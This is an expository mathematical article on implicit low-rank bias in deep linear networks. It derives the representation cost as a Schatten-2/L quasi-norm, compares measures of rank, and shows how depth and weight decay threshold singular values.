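# Implicit low-rank bias in deep linear networks: representation cost, depth, and the rank of interpolating solutions

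## Deep linear networks, interpolation, and how rank is measured

A deep linear network is a neural network without activation functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and passes the result to the next layer, so a network with weight matrices W_1, ..., W_L computes

f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x.

However many layers it has, a deep linear network only multiplies its input x by a single matrix A = W_L ⋯ W_1, called the end-to-end matrix or the product matrix. Theorists study such networks because training the separate layers is much harder to analyse than fitting A directly, and the difficulties resemble those of training ordinary networks. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, point to the nonconvex loss, the surplus of parameters and the nonlinear training dynamics, all in a model that can still be analysed exactly.

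As in ordinary networks, many settings of a deep linear network's weights may fit the data equally well, yet gradient descent tends toward particular ones, even when the training objective contains no term that favours them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias or implicit regularization. In deep linear networks, the bias is often toward low-rank matrices, whose outputs span only a few dimensions. Such matrices have few free parameters; a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 has 975, compared with 10,000 for an unrestricted one. If the relation behind the data is low-rank, a learner with this bias may therefore recover it from far fewer examples.

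### Depth and width

Depth, written L, is the number of weight matrices in the product, rather than the number of hidden layers. The networks in Wendin and Altafini's survey have h weight matrices and h − 1 hidden layers, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 2. The distinction matters because L appears in exponents. For instance, the smallest sum of squared weights needed to represent a given linear map depends on the map's singular values raised to the power 2/L.

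Adding linear layers can shrink the set of maps a network can express, but never enlarge it. *Learning Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019) notes that the rank of A is at most the smallest layer width, because the rank of a product is at most the rank of each factor. A network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of 5 units can therefore compute only matrices of rank 5 or less, however it is trained. To avoid this limit, theorists usually assume that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) points out that the deep network then expresses the same functions as a single matrix. When all widths are equal, for example, the network can represent any A by setting W_1 = A and every other layer to the identity. This assumption holds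 from here on, so a low-rank A cannot be due to the architecture.

### Many matrices fit the same data

An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights, or the function it computes, that fits every training example exactly. In regression with inputs x_i and targets y_i, this means A x_i = y_i for every i. If some direction v is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then A + u v^T also fits for any vector u, because v^T x_i = 0 for every i. If the inputs span the whole input space, at most one matrix fits.

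Even when A is unique, depth leaves the weights undetermined. For any invertible matrix P, the layers W_2 P^(-1) and P W_1 have the same product as W_2 and W_1. Wendin and Altafini, whose survey assumes enough data to fix A, prove that there are still infinitely many minimizing choices of weights, none of them isolated. More than one A can fit the data exactly only when there is too little data to determine A.

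Matrix completion is the standard test problem with such a shortage. The learner sees some entries of an unknown matrix, which serve as the training set, and must fill in the hidden entries, which serve as the test set. For example, the 2 by 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, t), where t is hidden, has determinant t − 1, so it has rank 1 when t = 1 and rank 2 otherwise. Every value of t fits the three visible entries, so a learner that arrives at t = 1 does so because of how it searches.

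### Training, losses and weight decay

Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth path governed by

dW_k/dt = −∂(loss)/∂W_k for each layer k.

It spares the analyst any discussion of step sizes, and most of the theorems on deep linear networks concern it.

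The square loss is the sum of squared differences between outputs and targets. If an exact fit exists, some finite weights make this loss zero, so training can converge to an interpolating solution.

Exponential-tailed losses are used for classification. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a network with one output, the margin of an example is m = y·Ax, which is positive when the classification is correct. The exponential loss is e^(−m) and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Both fall toward zero as the margin grows but never reach it, so once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, prove that on linearly separable data, under a mild condition on the initial loss, gradient flow drives the loss to zero and the norm of every layer to infinity. Because there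 is no final matrix to examine, results concern the limiting direction of the weights. Interpolation here means a margin of at least 1 on every example, which any separating classifier reaches after enough scaling.

Weight decay adds to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared weights. In gradient flow, a penalty of strength γ adds the term −γW_k, which shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. The objective then explicitly favors small weights, but the penalty applies to the layers, so its effect on A depends on how the layers combine.

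### What extra linear layers change

If a single matrix and a product of matrices express the same functions, it may seem odd that the choice affects the result. The completion problem above shows how it does. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to A. With L = 1, gradient flow moves A along −G. The loss does not depend on the hidden entry, so the corresponding entry of G is zero and t never moves. A learner that starts from the zero matrix ends with t = 0, a matrix of rank 2. With L = 2 the product rule gives

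dA/dt = −(G W_1^T W_1 + W_2 W_2^T G).

Multiplication by W_1^T W_1 and W_2 W_2^T mixes the entries of G, so errors on the visible entries now change the hidden one. The available matrices and their losses are the same as before, but training takes a different path through them.

This separation makes linear networks useful for isolating the effect of depth. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, used them to study training speed and found that extra linear layers act as a preconditioner, reshaping the gradient in a way that can speed up convergence. The effect carries over to networks that also contain nonlinearities. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) recommends replacing the linear transformations in such networks with products of two or more matrices as a practical way to speed up training, and illustrates this on a convolutional network.

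Depth affects which solution gradient descent reaches, as well as how fast it gets there. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) completed random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 by gradient descent from small weights, with all hidden widths set to 100 so that the architecture did not constrain the rank. When few entries were observed, networks of depth L = 3 and L = 4 reconstructed the missing entries much more accurately than networks of depth L = 2. With more entries observed, all three depths did well. These results are empirical, and the general principle behind them remains partly conjectural. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) still presents the low-rank bias of gradient flow from small weights as an expectation, based on an analogy with a simpler vector problem, and tests it on 20 by 20 matrices of rank 2.

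### Three measures of rank

Every matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. The lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the matrix's singular values, σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ ... ≥ 0. For a diagonal matrix, they are the absolute values of the diagonal entries. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

Rank, the number of nonzero singular values, is a seriously flawed measure of what training produces because a tiny perturbation can change it, as Ipsen and Saibaba (2024) stress in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*. Gradient descent stopped after finitely many steps rarely leaves a singular value at exactly zero, so a trained matrix will usually have full rank even if some of its singular values are tiny. In some problems, running training to its limit does not help either. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep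 Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, consider matrix completions with rows (t, 1) and (1, 0), where t is the missing entry. The determinant is −1 for every t, so every completion has rank 2. At t = 0 the singular values are 1 and 1, but at t = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is very nearly rank 1 relative to its size.

Two continuous substitutes register that difference. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value:

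stable rank = (σ_1² + σ_2² + ...) / σ_1².

The effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed in 2007, treats the singular values as a probability distribution. Divide each by their sum to get p_i = σ_i / (σ_1 + σ_2 + ...), then take the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

For a nonzero matrix, both lie between 1 and the rank. Both equal 1 exactly when the matrix has rank 1, and both equal the rank when all nonzero singular values are the same.

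The diagonal matrix with entries 8, 1 and 1 has rank 3 and stable rank (64 + 1 + 1)/64, or about 1.03. Its normalized singular values are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have entropy 0.639, so its effective rank is exp(0.639), or about 1.89. For any nonzero matrix, the rank is at least the effective rank, which is at least the stable rank. The second inequality holds because entropy is at least minus the logarithm of the largest probability, so the effective rank is at least (σ_1 + σ_2 + ...)/σ_1. Squaring each ratio σ_i/σ_1 in this sum gives the stable rank, and it cannot increase the sum because no ratio exceeds 1. A stable rank near 1 is therefore weaker evidence of low rank than an effective rank near 1, because after squaring, the smaller singular values contribute very little. Ipsen and Saibaba give a matrix of any size n whose singular values halve at each step. Its rank is n, but its stable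 rank never exceeds 4/3.

Papers use these names inconsistently, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Ipsen and Saibaba report that some authors call the stable rank the "effective rank" or the "numerical rank". Huh and colleagues use Roy and Vetterli's definition but leave out the exponential, so their figures are entropies. On that scale the matrix above has a value of 0.64, which is impossible for a rank, and a value of 2.0 corresponds to an effective rank of about 7.4.

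### The rank of the map and the rank of the layers

"Training finds low-rank solutions" can mean that the end-to-end matrix A has low rank, or that each weight matrix W_k does. If every W_k has low rank, so does A, because the rank of a product is at most the rank of each factor. But A can have low rank even if some of the W_k do not.

The rank of the product A can differ from the ranks of its layers, most visibly when the network has a single output. A is then one row, so its rank is at most 1 regardless of training, but the hidden layers can have higher rank. For example, let W_2 be the row (1, 0) and let W_1 have rows (1, 1) and (5, −7). W_1 has rank 2, but W_2 multiplies its second row by zero, so the product is (1, 1), which has rank 1. Ji and Telgarsky prove that, on separable data with an exponential or logistic loss, every layer divided by its norm converges to a matrix of rank 1.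 A single output does not force the hidden layers to have rank 1, so this result describes an effect of training.

With several outputs, the end-to-end matrix A can have rank greater than one, and its rank is the main concern of matrix completion. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) discuss as rank minimization both the research on two-layer linear networks with several outputs and the square loss, and Ji and Telgarsky's theorem for one output. In the matrix-completion work the low-rank matrix is A, while in the theorem each W_k has low rank. A network with nonlinearities throughout has no end-to-end matrix, so rank can refer only to its layers or the features they compute.

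The stable rank, a continuous measure, does not obey the product rule. In a numerical version of an example from Ipsen and Saibaba, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1, 10) and (1, 1, 0.1) have stable ranks of 1.02 and 2.01, but their product is the identity, which has a stable rank of 3. Low stable rank in every layer therefore does not guarantee low stable rank in A.

The gap can also run the other way. The diagonal matrix (8, 1, 1) is the product of three equal layers (2, 1, 1), and the layers look further from rank 1 than the map they compute:

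| Measure | End-to-end matrix (8, 1, 1) | Each of three layers (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 3 | 3 |
| Stable rank | 1.03 | 1.50 |
| Effective rank | 1.89 | 2.83 |

An even split of this kind is typical of balanced weights, in which adjacent layers share their nonzero singular values. The same map can also be split unevenly, for example by putting all of (8, 1, 1) into the first layer and leaving the other two as identities, which gives stable ranks of 1.03, 3 and 3. Both splits have the same square loss but different weight-decay penalties. The squared weights sum to 66 + 3 + 3 = 72 for the uneven split and 3 × 6 = 18 for the even one, which is the minimum for any three layers with this product.

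## The representation cost of a linear map

The minimum of 18 for three layers whose product is (8, 1, 1) is an example of a representation cost, the smallest sum of squared weights with which a given architecture can compute a given function. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, study this quantity for many architectures. For a deep linear network of depth L it is

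R_L(A) = min (‖W_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖²) over all weights with W_L ⋯ W_1 = A,

where ‖W‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of W.

### Weight decay as a penalty on the map

Weight decay penalizes the layers, but its effect on the end-to-end matrix is exactly a penalty of size R_L(A). Let ℓ(A) be the training loss, which depends on the weights only through their product. Training with weight decay of strength λ means minimizing

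ℓ(W_L ⋯ W_1) + λ (‖W_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖²).

This minimization can proceed in two stages. The first fixes A and finds the weights with the smallest penalty among those whose product is A. This choice does not affect the loss, and it reduces the penalty to λR_L(A). The second stage minimizes ℓ(A) + λR_L(A) over matrices A. The argument does not use linearity, so it holds for any parameterized model.

Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, show for the square loss that the product of any optimal set of weights is an optimal A, and that every optimal A is the product of some optimal set of weights. This equivalence concerns only global minima. Gradient descent may converge elsewhere, and partway through training the weights usually have a larger penalty than the minimum for the same map.

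Kamber and Parhi divide the sum of squares by L, as do Ongie and Willett (2022) in *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks*, which studies networks that also contain a ReLU layer. The division doesn't affect comparisons between matrices at one depth, but it does affect comparisons between depths at a fixed λ, because a coefficient of λ in their convention equals λ/L here.

### The cost in terms of singular values

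With hidden layers wide enough not to restrict the rank, Dai and colleagues' theorem for fully connected networks gives

R_L(A) = L (σ_1^(2/L) + σ_2^(2/L) + ⋯ + σ_r^(2/L)),

where σ_1, ..., σ_r are the nonzero singular values of A. For the matrix (8, 1, 1) and L = 3, this is 3 × (4 + 1 + 1) = 18.

The Schatten-p quasi-norm of a matrix is (σ_1^p + ⋯ + σ_r^p)^(1/p), so the sum in brackets is the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm raised to the power 2/L, and the cost is L times that. With a single matrix, p = 2 and the cost is the sum of squared entries. With two layers, p = 1 and the cost is twice the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Each further layer lowers p, and for p below 1 the triangle inequality fails, which is why the general term is "quasi-norm".

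The formula is older than its use in deep learning. Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola gave the two-layer case in 2004. Shang, Liu and Cheng (2016), in *Unified Scalable Equivalent Formulations for Schatten Quasi-Norms*, and Xu, Lin and Zha (2016), in *A Unified Convex Surrogate for the Schatten-p Norm*, independently extended it to any number of factors. The 2016 papers started from the Schatten penalty as a way to get low-rank matrices, but existing algorithms for it computed a singular value decomposition at every step, which is slow for large matrices. Replacing the matrix with a product of factors, each with a simple smooth penalty, avoided this. Deep learning theory uses the same identity in the other direction, starting with the factors and their squared penalty and deriving the Schatten penalty from them.

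A recent example is *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026), which studies grokking, where a network generalizes only long after it has fit its training data. The paper models the slower of two training timescales with a deep linear network in which the Schatten penalty gradually reshapes the product matrix.

### Proof of the formula

The proof shows that the formula is a lower bound on the cost of any choice of weights, and then gives weights that attain it. Let A = W_L ⋯ W_1 have rank r, and write σ_i(W) for the i-th largest singular value of W.

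**A bound on products of singular values.** The product of the k largest singular values of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can enlarge a k-dimensional volume. For k = 1, this is the greatest stretch of any vector. A volume that passes through L layers in turn grows by at most the product of the layers' separate factors. If y_i = σ_i(W_1) ⋯ σ_i(W_L), it follows that

σ_1(A) ⋯ σ_k(A) ≤ y_1 ⋯ y_k for every k up to r.

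The same bound can fail for an individual singular value, so it has to cover the k largest together. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1, 10) and (1, 1, 0.1) multiply to the identity, whose third-largest singular value is 1, but their own third-largest singular values, 1 and 0.1, multiply to 0.1.

**From products to sums of powers.** For any p > 0, the inequalities above imply

σ_1(A)^p + ⋯ + σ_r(A)^p ≤ y_1^p + ⋯ + y_r^p.

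To see this, let a_i = p ln σ_i(A) and b_i = p ln y_i. Both are finite, because a product has rank r only if every factor has rank at least r. The exponential function lies above each of its tangents, so

e^(b_i) − e^(a_i) ≥ e^(a_i) (b_i − a_i).

We now sum these over i. By the bound on products, the running totals of b_i − a_i are never negative. The multipliers e^(a_i) are positive and do not increase with i, so the sum of e^(a_i)(b_i − a_i) cannot be negative, which proves the claim. For two matrices, Xu and colleagues take the inequality from a textbook by Horn and Johnson and build their proof on it. Shang and colleagues instead prove the two-factor case with Hölder's inequality, then extend it to three factors by splitting one factor into two.

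**The arithmetic-geometric mean inequality.** Set p = 2/L. Then y_i^(2/L) is the geometric mean of the L numbers σ_i(W_1)², ..., σ_i(W_L)², and a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean:

y_i^(2/L) ≤ (σ_i(W_1)² + ⋯ + σ_i(W_L)²) / L.

The squared singular values of a matrix sum to its squared Frobenius norm. Summing over i therefore gives

L (σ_1(A)^(2/L) + ⋯ + σ_r(A)^(2/L)) ≤ ‖W_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖²,

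so no weights with product A can cost less than the formula.

**Weights that attain the bound.** Write the singular value decomposition of A as UΣV^T, where Σ is the r by r diagonal matrix of nonzero singular values and U and V have orthonormal columns. For L ≥ 2, take

W_1 = Σ^(1/L) V^T, W_2 = ⋯ = W_(L−1) = Σ^(1/L), W_L = U Σ^(1/L),

with zeros in any unused rows and columns. The product is A. Each layer has singular values σ_i^(1/L), so each contributes σ_1^(2/L) + ⋯ + σ_r^(2/L) to the total, and L of them add up to the formula.

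This construction needs only r units in each hidden layer, and Dai and colleagues' width condition guarantees at least that many for every A. Once the layers are wide enough to compute a given map, making them wider does not change its cost.

### The structure of the cheapest weights

The explicit factors above are not the only ones that attain the minimum, but all the others share their main feature. Take weights of minimal cost, multiply W_k on the left by I + εS for any square matrix S and a small ε, and multiply W_(k+1) on the right by the inverse. The end-to-end matrix stays the same. To first order, the sum of squares changes by

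2ε · trace[S (W_k W_k^T − W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1))].

At a minimizer, this change must be zero for every S, so W_(k+1)^T W_(k+1) = W_k W_k^T. This balancedness condition implies that adjacent layers have the same nonzero singular values. Kamber and Parhi state the result for minimizers of the square loss with weight decay and credit it to Chen and colleagues (2025).

Conversely, if every adjacent pair is balanced, repeated substitution gives A^T A = (W_1^T W_1)^L. The nonzero singular values of every layer are then the L-th roots of those of A, so the weights attain the minimal cost, R_L(A).

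At minimal cost, every layer has exactly the rank of the end-to-end matrix, whereas with general weights a low-rank map can have layers of higher rank. The continuous measures of rank still differ between the map and its layers, because taking L-th roots evens out the singular values, as it did for (8, 1, 1).

Penalizing the product of the layers' norms instead of the sum of their squares would order the maps the same way. Shang and colleagues prove that the smallest possible value of ‖W_1‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ is the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm itself.

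### How depth changes the ordering of matrices

The diagonal matrices (1, 1) and (2, 0) have the same nuclear norm but different ranks.

| Depth L | Cost of diag(1, 1), rank 2 | Cost of diag(2, 0), rank 1 | Cost of diag(1, 1) divided by L | Cost of diag(2, 0) divided by L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 4.76 | 2.00 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 5.66 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 20.00 | 11.49 | 2.00 | 1.15 |

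With a single layer, the representation cost is 2 for the rank-2 matrix and 4 for the rank-1 matrix. With two layers, the costs are equal. With three or more, the rank-1 matrix has the lower cost, and the gap grows with depth.

At depth L, a singular value σ contributes Lσ^(2/L) to the representation cost. Raising it from 1 to 1.01 adds about 0.02 at every depth. Raising it from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.0001 for a single matrix, 0.02 at L = 2, 0.14 at L = 3, 0.40 at L = 4 and 3.98 at L = 10. For L > 2 the slope at zero is infinite, so a small increase in a nonzero singular value adds less to the representation cost than the same increase in a zero one.

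At any finite depth, the representation cost still depends on the size of the singular values, so a large enough rank-1 matrix has a higher cost than a small matrix of higher rank. For example, a rank-1 matrix with singular value s has a lower cost than diag(1, 1) only when s is below 2^(L/2), which is about 2.8 at L = 3 and 32 at L = 10.

The same table shows that the penalty stops being convex once L exceeds 2. At L = 3, the penalty is 4.76 for both diag(2, 0) and diag(0, 2), but 6 for their average, diag(1, 1). If the penalty were convex, its value at the average of two matrices would never exceed the average of its values at those matrices. With a convex loss, two-layer weight decay therefore leads to a convex problem in A, while deeper networks lead to a nonconvex one that may have several separate minima.

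For every depth L ≥ 2, the representation cost satisfies R_L(A + B) ≤ R_L(A) + R_L(B). To prove this, we take a network for A and a network for B, each with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, place them side by side, and add their outputs in the last layer. The combined network computes A + B, and its sum of squared weights is the total for the two networks.

### The limit of infinite depth

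As L grows, the exponent 2/L falls to zero. Any positive number raised to a power near zero is near 1, while zero stays zero, so

R_L(A)/L = σ_1^(2/L) + ⋯ + σ_r^(2/L) → r = rank(A).

The division by L is necessary, since the undivided cost of any nonzero matrix goes to infinity. A closer approximation shows what the limit hides. For large L, σ^(2/L) is about 1 + (2 ln σ)/L, which gives

R_L(A) ≈ L · rank(A) + 2 ln(σ_1 ⋯ σ_r).

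In a very deep network, increasing the rank by one adds roughly L to the representation cost, while doubling an existing singular value adds about 1.4 regardless of depth. Among matrices of equal rank, the one whose nonzero singular values have the smallest product has the lowest cost at large enough depth.

R_L(A)/L converges slowly to the rank of A when A has small singular values. A singular value of 0.001 contributes 0.25 at L = 10 and 0.87 at L = 100, compared with 1 in the limit. At any fixed depth, some full-rank matrices have a representation cost close to that of a rank-1 matrix. At practical depths, R_L(A)/L is therefore a softened measure of rank, and a low value does not guarantee that the exact rank of A is low.

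Ongie and Parhi's *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026), which develops a general theory of representation costs, shows that this softness has a mathematical advantage. The theory must account for sequences of functions, each computable by some network, that converge to a function no finite network can compute. The cost must be extended to such limits before one can guarantee that a minimum-cost function exists or that the problems over weights and over functions have matching solutions.

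This difficulty does not arise for linear networks. A limit of linear maps is linear, and at each finite depth R_L(A), unlike the rank, varies continuously with the entries of A because the singular values do. Ongie and Parhi conclude that their extended definition of the cost agrees with the original one and adds no new functions.

The paper presents the linear case as a warm-up before examining how much of it carries over to ReLU networks, and does not claim the singular-value formula as new. The linear case already shows the exponent 2/L, the loss of convexity beyond two layers, and the approach to the rank as L grows. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) had earlier made similar use of the infinite-depth limit, as the model for a notion of rank for nonlinear functions.

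The Schatten-p quasi-norm of A also gives a bound on the gap between training and test loss for linear classifiers (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025, *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*). As p approaches zero, the number of examples the bound requires scales, up to logarithmic factors, as the rank times the sum of the input and output dimensions. For a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5, that product is 1,000. The result is an upper bound for a map that already has a small quasi-norm, and it does not show that training finds such a map.

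### Networks with a single output

When the network has one output, A is a row vector a and has at most one nonzero singular value, its Euclidean length ‖a‖. The formula reduces to

R_L(a) = L ‖a‖^(2/L).

This cost increases with ‖a‖ at every depth L, so depth does not change which of two predictors has the lower cost. Among predictors that interpolate the data, the one with the smallest ‖a‖ always has the lowest cost. Depth does change how steeply the cost rises with ‖a‖, so it can still affect how far weight decay shrinks a predictor when training trades some accuracy for smaller weights.

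Depth also makes no difference to which classifier a fully connected linear network with one output learns when it is trained without weight decay. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, found that gradient descent on separable data with the exponential loss approaches the maximum-margin classifier in Euclidean norm at any depth, assuming that the loss goes to zero and the relevant directions converge.

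Depth does not bias a one-output map toward lower rank. But the hidden layers are balanced when the representation cost is minimal, so each has rank exactly 1 if the predictor is nonzero.

### Other linear architectures

The Schatten formula depends on the layers being fully connected. Other linear networks can compute the same maps with different representation costs, some of which have little to do with rank.

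In a diagonal linear network, every layer but the last multiplies each coordinate of its input by its own weight. The last layer is an ordinary matrix. Coordinates never mix before the last layer, so the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality applies to each one separately. If a_1, ..., a_n are the columns of A, one for each input coordinate, Dai and colleagues obtain the cost

L (‖a_1‖^(2/L) + ⋯ + ‖a_n‖^(2/L)).

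Depth now favors matrices with few nonzero columns, which are maps that ignore most of their inputs.

In a convolutional linear network, every layer but the last slides a filter across its input. If the filters are as long as the input and wrap around at the ends, the Fourier transform turns each convolution into a separate multiplication at each frequency. The cost then has the same form as for the diagonal network, but is computed from the columns of A after each row is Fourier transformed. Depth therefore favors maps that respond to few frequencies. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that filters shorter than the input, which are usual in practice, can change this bias.

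Three 2 by 2 matrices show how far the architectures disagree. At L = 4 the formulas give these costs:

| Architecture | Identity, rank 2 | diag(2, 0), rank 1 | All entries 1, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 8.00 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| Diagonal | 8.00 | 5.66 | 9.51 |
| Convolutional | 8.00 | 9.51 | 5.66 |

Both rank-1 matrices have a lower representation cost than the identity only in the fully connected network. In the diagonal network, the all-ones matrix has a higher cost than the identity because it uses both inputs. In the convolutional network, diag(2, 0) has a higher cost than the identity because selecting one coordinate requires both frequencies. A preference for low rank thus comes from depth combined with fully connected layers, not from depth alone.

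Dai and colleagues also ask which penalties an architecture can produce. For one-output networks in which all paths have equal length and no two connections share a weight, the penalty can be the ℓ_p quasi-norm of the predictor exactly when 2/p is a whole number, so p can be 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on. No network of this kind can produce the elastic net, a common penalty that adds a multiple of the Euclidean norm to the sum of absolute values.

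Residual networks add connections that skip layers, so the end-to-end matrix is a sum of products along paths of different lengths. Scaling a map by a factor c multiplies its representation cost along a path of d layers by c^(2/d), so short paths have lower cost for small maps and long paths have lower cost for large ones. For example, a rank-1 map with singular value s has cost 2s along a two-layer path and 4√s along a four-layer path, and the two are equal at s = 4.

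Dai and colleagues prove the corresponding limits when all the paths have different lengths. The ratio of the residual network's cost to the cost of the shortest path alone tends to 1 as the map shrinks toward zero, and the ratio to the cost of the longest path alone tends to 1 as the map grows without bound. In the example with fully connected paths of two and four layers, very small multiples of diag(1, 1) and diag(2, 0) have nearly the same cost, as they do at L = 2. For very large multiples, the rank-2 matrix has about 1.41 times the cost of the rank-1 matrix, as it does at L = 4.

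## How depth and weight decay set the rank of the fitted matrix

When weight decay is very weak, the fit is nearly exact, and the penalty only determines which of the matrices that fit the data is selected. As the weight decay strength tends to zero, the fitted matrix at the global minimum of the training objective approaches an interpolating matrix with the smallest representation cost R_L(A). The rank of that matrix depends on both the depth and the data.

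### Exact interpolation

Suppose both diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 matrix are 1 and the off-diagonal entries are hidden. The identity matrix fits the known entries and has rank 2, with singular values 1 and 1. The all-ones matrix also fits them but has rank 1, with a single nonzero singular value of 2. At a given depth L, the representation cost depends only on the singular values. The two matrices have equal cost at L = 2, but the all-ones matrix has the lower cost at L = 3 (4.76 against 6) and at L = 4 (5.66 against 8).

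The tie at L = 2 includes many other matrices. If both hidden entries equal t, with t between −1 and 1, the singular values are 1 + t and 1 − t. These sum to 2, so every such completion costs 4. No completion costs less, because the nuclear norm is at least the trace. Weak weight decay therefore does not favor rank 1 in a two-layer network here. With three or more layers, the sum (1 + t)^(2/L) + (1 − t)^(2/L) is largest at t = 0 and smallest at t = 1 and t = −1, the two values that give rank 1. Minimizing the cost at these depths therefore gives rank 1 in this problem, but the all-ones matrix and the one with −1 off the diagonal still have equal cost.

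However, the completion with the lowest representation cost does not always have the lowest rank. Suppose instead that the off-diagonal entries are 1, one diagonal entry is 0.01, and the other is a hidden entry x. The determinant is 0.01x − 1, so the matrix has rank 1 only when x = 100. Its one nonzero singular value is then 100.01. Setting x = 0 gives rank 2, with singular values of about 1.005 and 0.995.

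| Depth L | Cost with 0 filled in, rank 2 | Cost with 100 filled in, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 200.02 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 64.64 |
| 10 | 20.00 | 25.12 |
| 13 | 26.00 | 26.40 |
| 14 | 28.00 | 27.03 |

The rank-1 completion has the lower representation cost only when L ≥ 14. (Using the best small value, about 0.01(L − 1), instead of 0 changes the cost by less than 0.01 percent.) If the visible diagonal entry is a small number ε, the rank-1 completion needs the missing entry to be 1/ε, and its representation cost is lower once L exceeds roughly 2 log₂(1/ε). Each halving of ε adds two layers to the required depth. At ε = 0 the problem becomes the one Razin and Cohen studied, in which no completion has rank 1.

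For L ≥ 3, both fillings are close to local minima of the cost. The value 100 is itself a local minimum because the cost rises infinitely steeply as a singular value moves away from zero. Training can end at the other minimum even when the rank-1 completion has the lowest cost.

### Thresholding the singular values

Stronger weight decay trades accuracy for smaller weights, so the fitted matrix no longer matches the data exactly. The trade-off has an exact solution when the data specify a whole target matrix Y. This happens in regression when the inputs are whitened, meaning that the sum of x_i x_i^T is the identity. The square loss then equals ‖A − Y‖² plus a constant, with Y = Σ y_i x_i^T. The objective is

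½‖W_L ⋯ W_1 − Y‖² + (λ/2)(‖W_1‖² + ⋯ + ‖W_L‖²).

Replacing the sum of squared weights by its smallest value for each A turns this into

½‖A − Y‖² + (λL/2)(s_1^(2/L) + s_2^(2/L) + ⋯),

where s_1, s_2, ... are the singular values of A. Let τ_1, τ_2, ... be those of Y, both lists in decreasing order. Only one part of this expression depends on the singular vectors of A: the inner product of A and Y, which enters with a minus sign. By von Neumann's trace inequality it is at most s_1τ_1 + s_2τ_2 + ⋯, and it reaches that value when A and Y share their singular vectors. The best A therefore has the singular vectors of Y, and the problem splits, as Kamber and Parhi show, into a separate one for each singular value: minimize

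½(s − τ)² + (λL/2) s^(2/L) over s ≥ 0.

With one layer, the solution is s = τ/(1 + λ), so every singular value shrinks by the same factor and the rank stays the same. With two layers, the penalty is λs, and the solution is s = τ − λ if τ exceeds λ and s = 0 otherwise. This rule, called soft thresholding, removes small singular values and reduces the others by λ, and s changes continuously as τ crosses λ.

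For L ≥ 3 the penalty has infinite slope at zero, so s = 0 is always a local minimum. Any positive candidate must satisfy

τ = s + λ s^(−(1 − 2/L)).

For large enough τ this equation has two solutions. The smaller is a local maximum and the larger a local minimum. The larger one is the global minimum only if its objective is below ½τ², the value at s = 0. At the threshold the two values are equal, which gives the second equation

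τ = s/2 + (λL/2) s^(−(1 − 2/L)).

Subtracting one equation from the other and solving for s yields

s* = (λ(L − 2))^(L/(2L − 2)) and τ* = s* (L − 1)/(L − 2).

A target singular value below τ* becomes 0. As τ rises past τ*, the fitted value jumps from 0 to s*, which is half the threshold at L = 3 and two thirds of it at L = 4. With λ = 0.1, a target with singular values 2, 0.45 and 0.33 gives these results:

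| Depth L | Threshold | Fitted value for 2 | For 0.45 | For 0.33 | Rank of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1.92 | 0.30 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.93 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Greater depth raises the threshold and leaves the large singular values closer to their targets. In very deep networks the threshold is near √(λL), and singular values well above it hardly shrink, so the fit does little more than delete the small ones. The threshold rises partly because more layers mean more weights to penalize. But it still rises in this example when the penalty is divided by the depth. With λL fixed at 0.2, the thresholds at L = 2, 3 and 4 are 0.10, 0.26 and 0.32.

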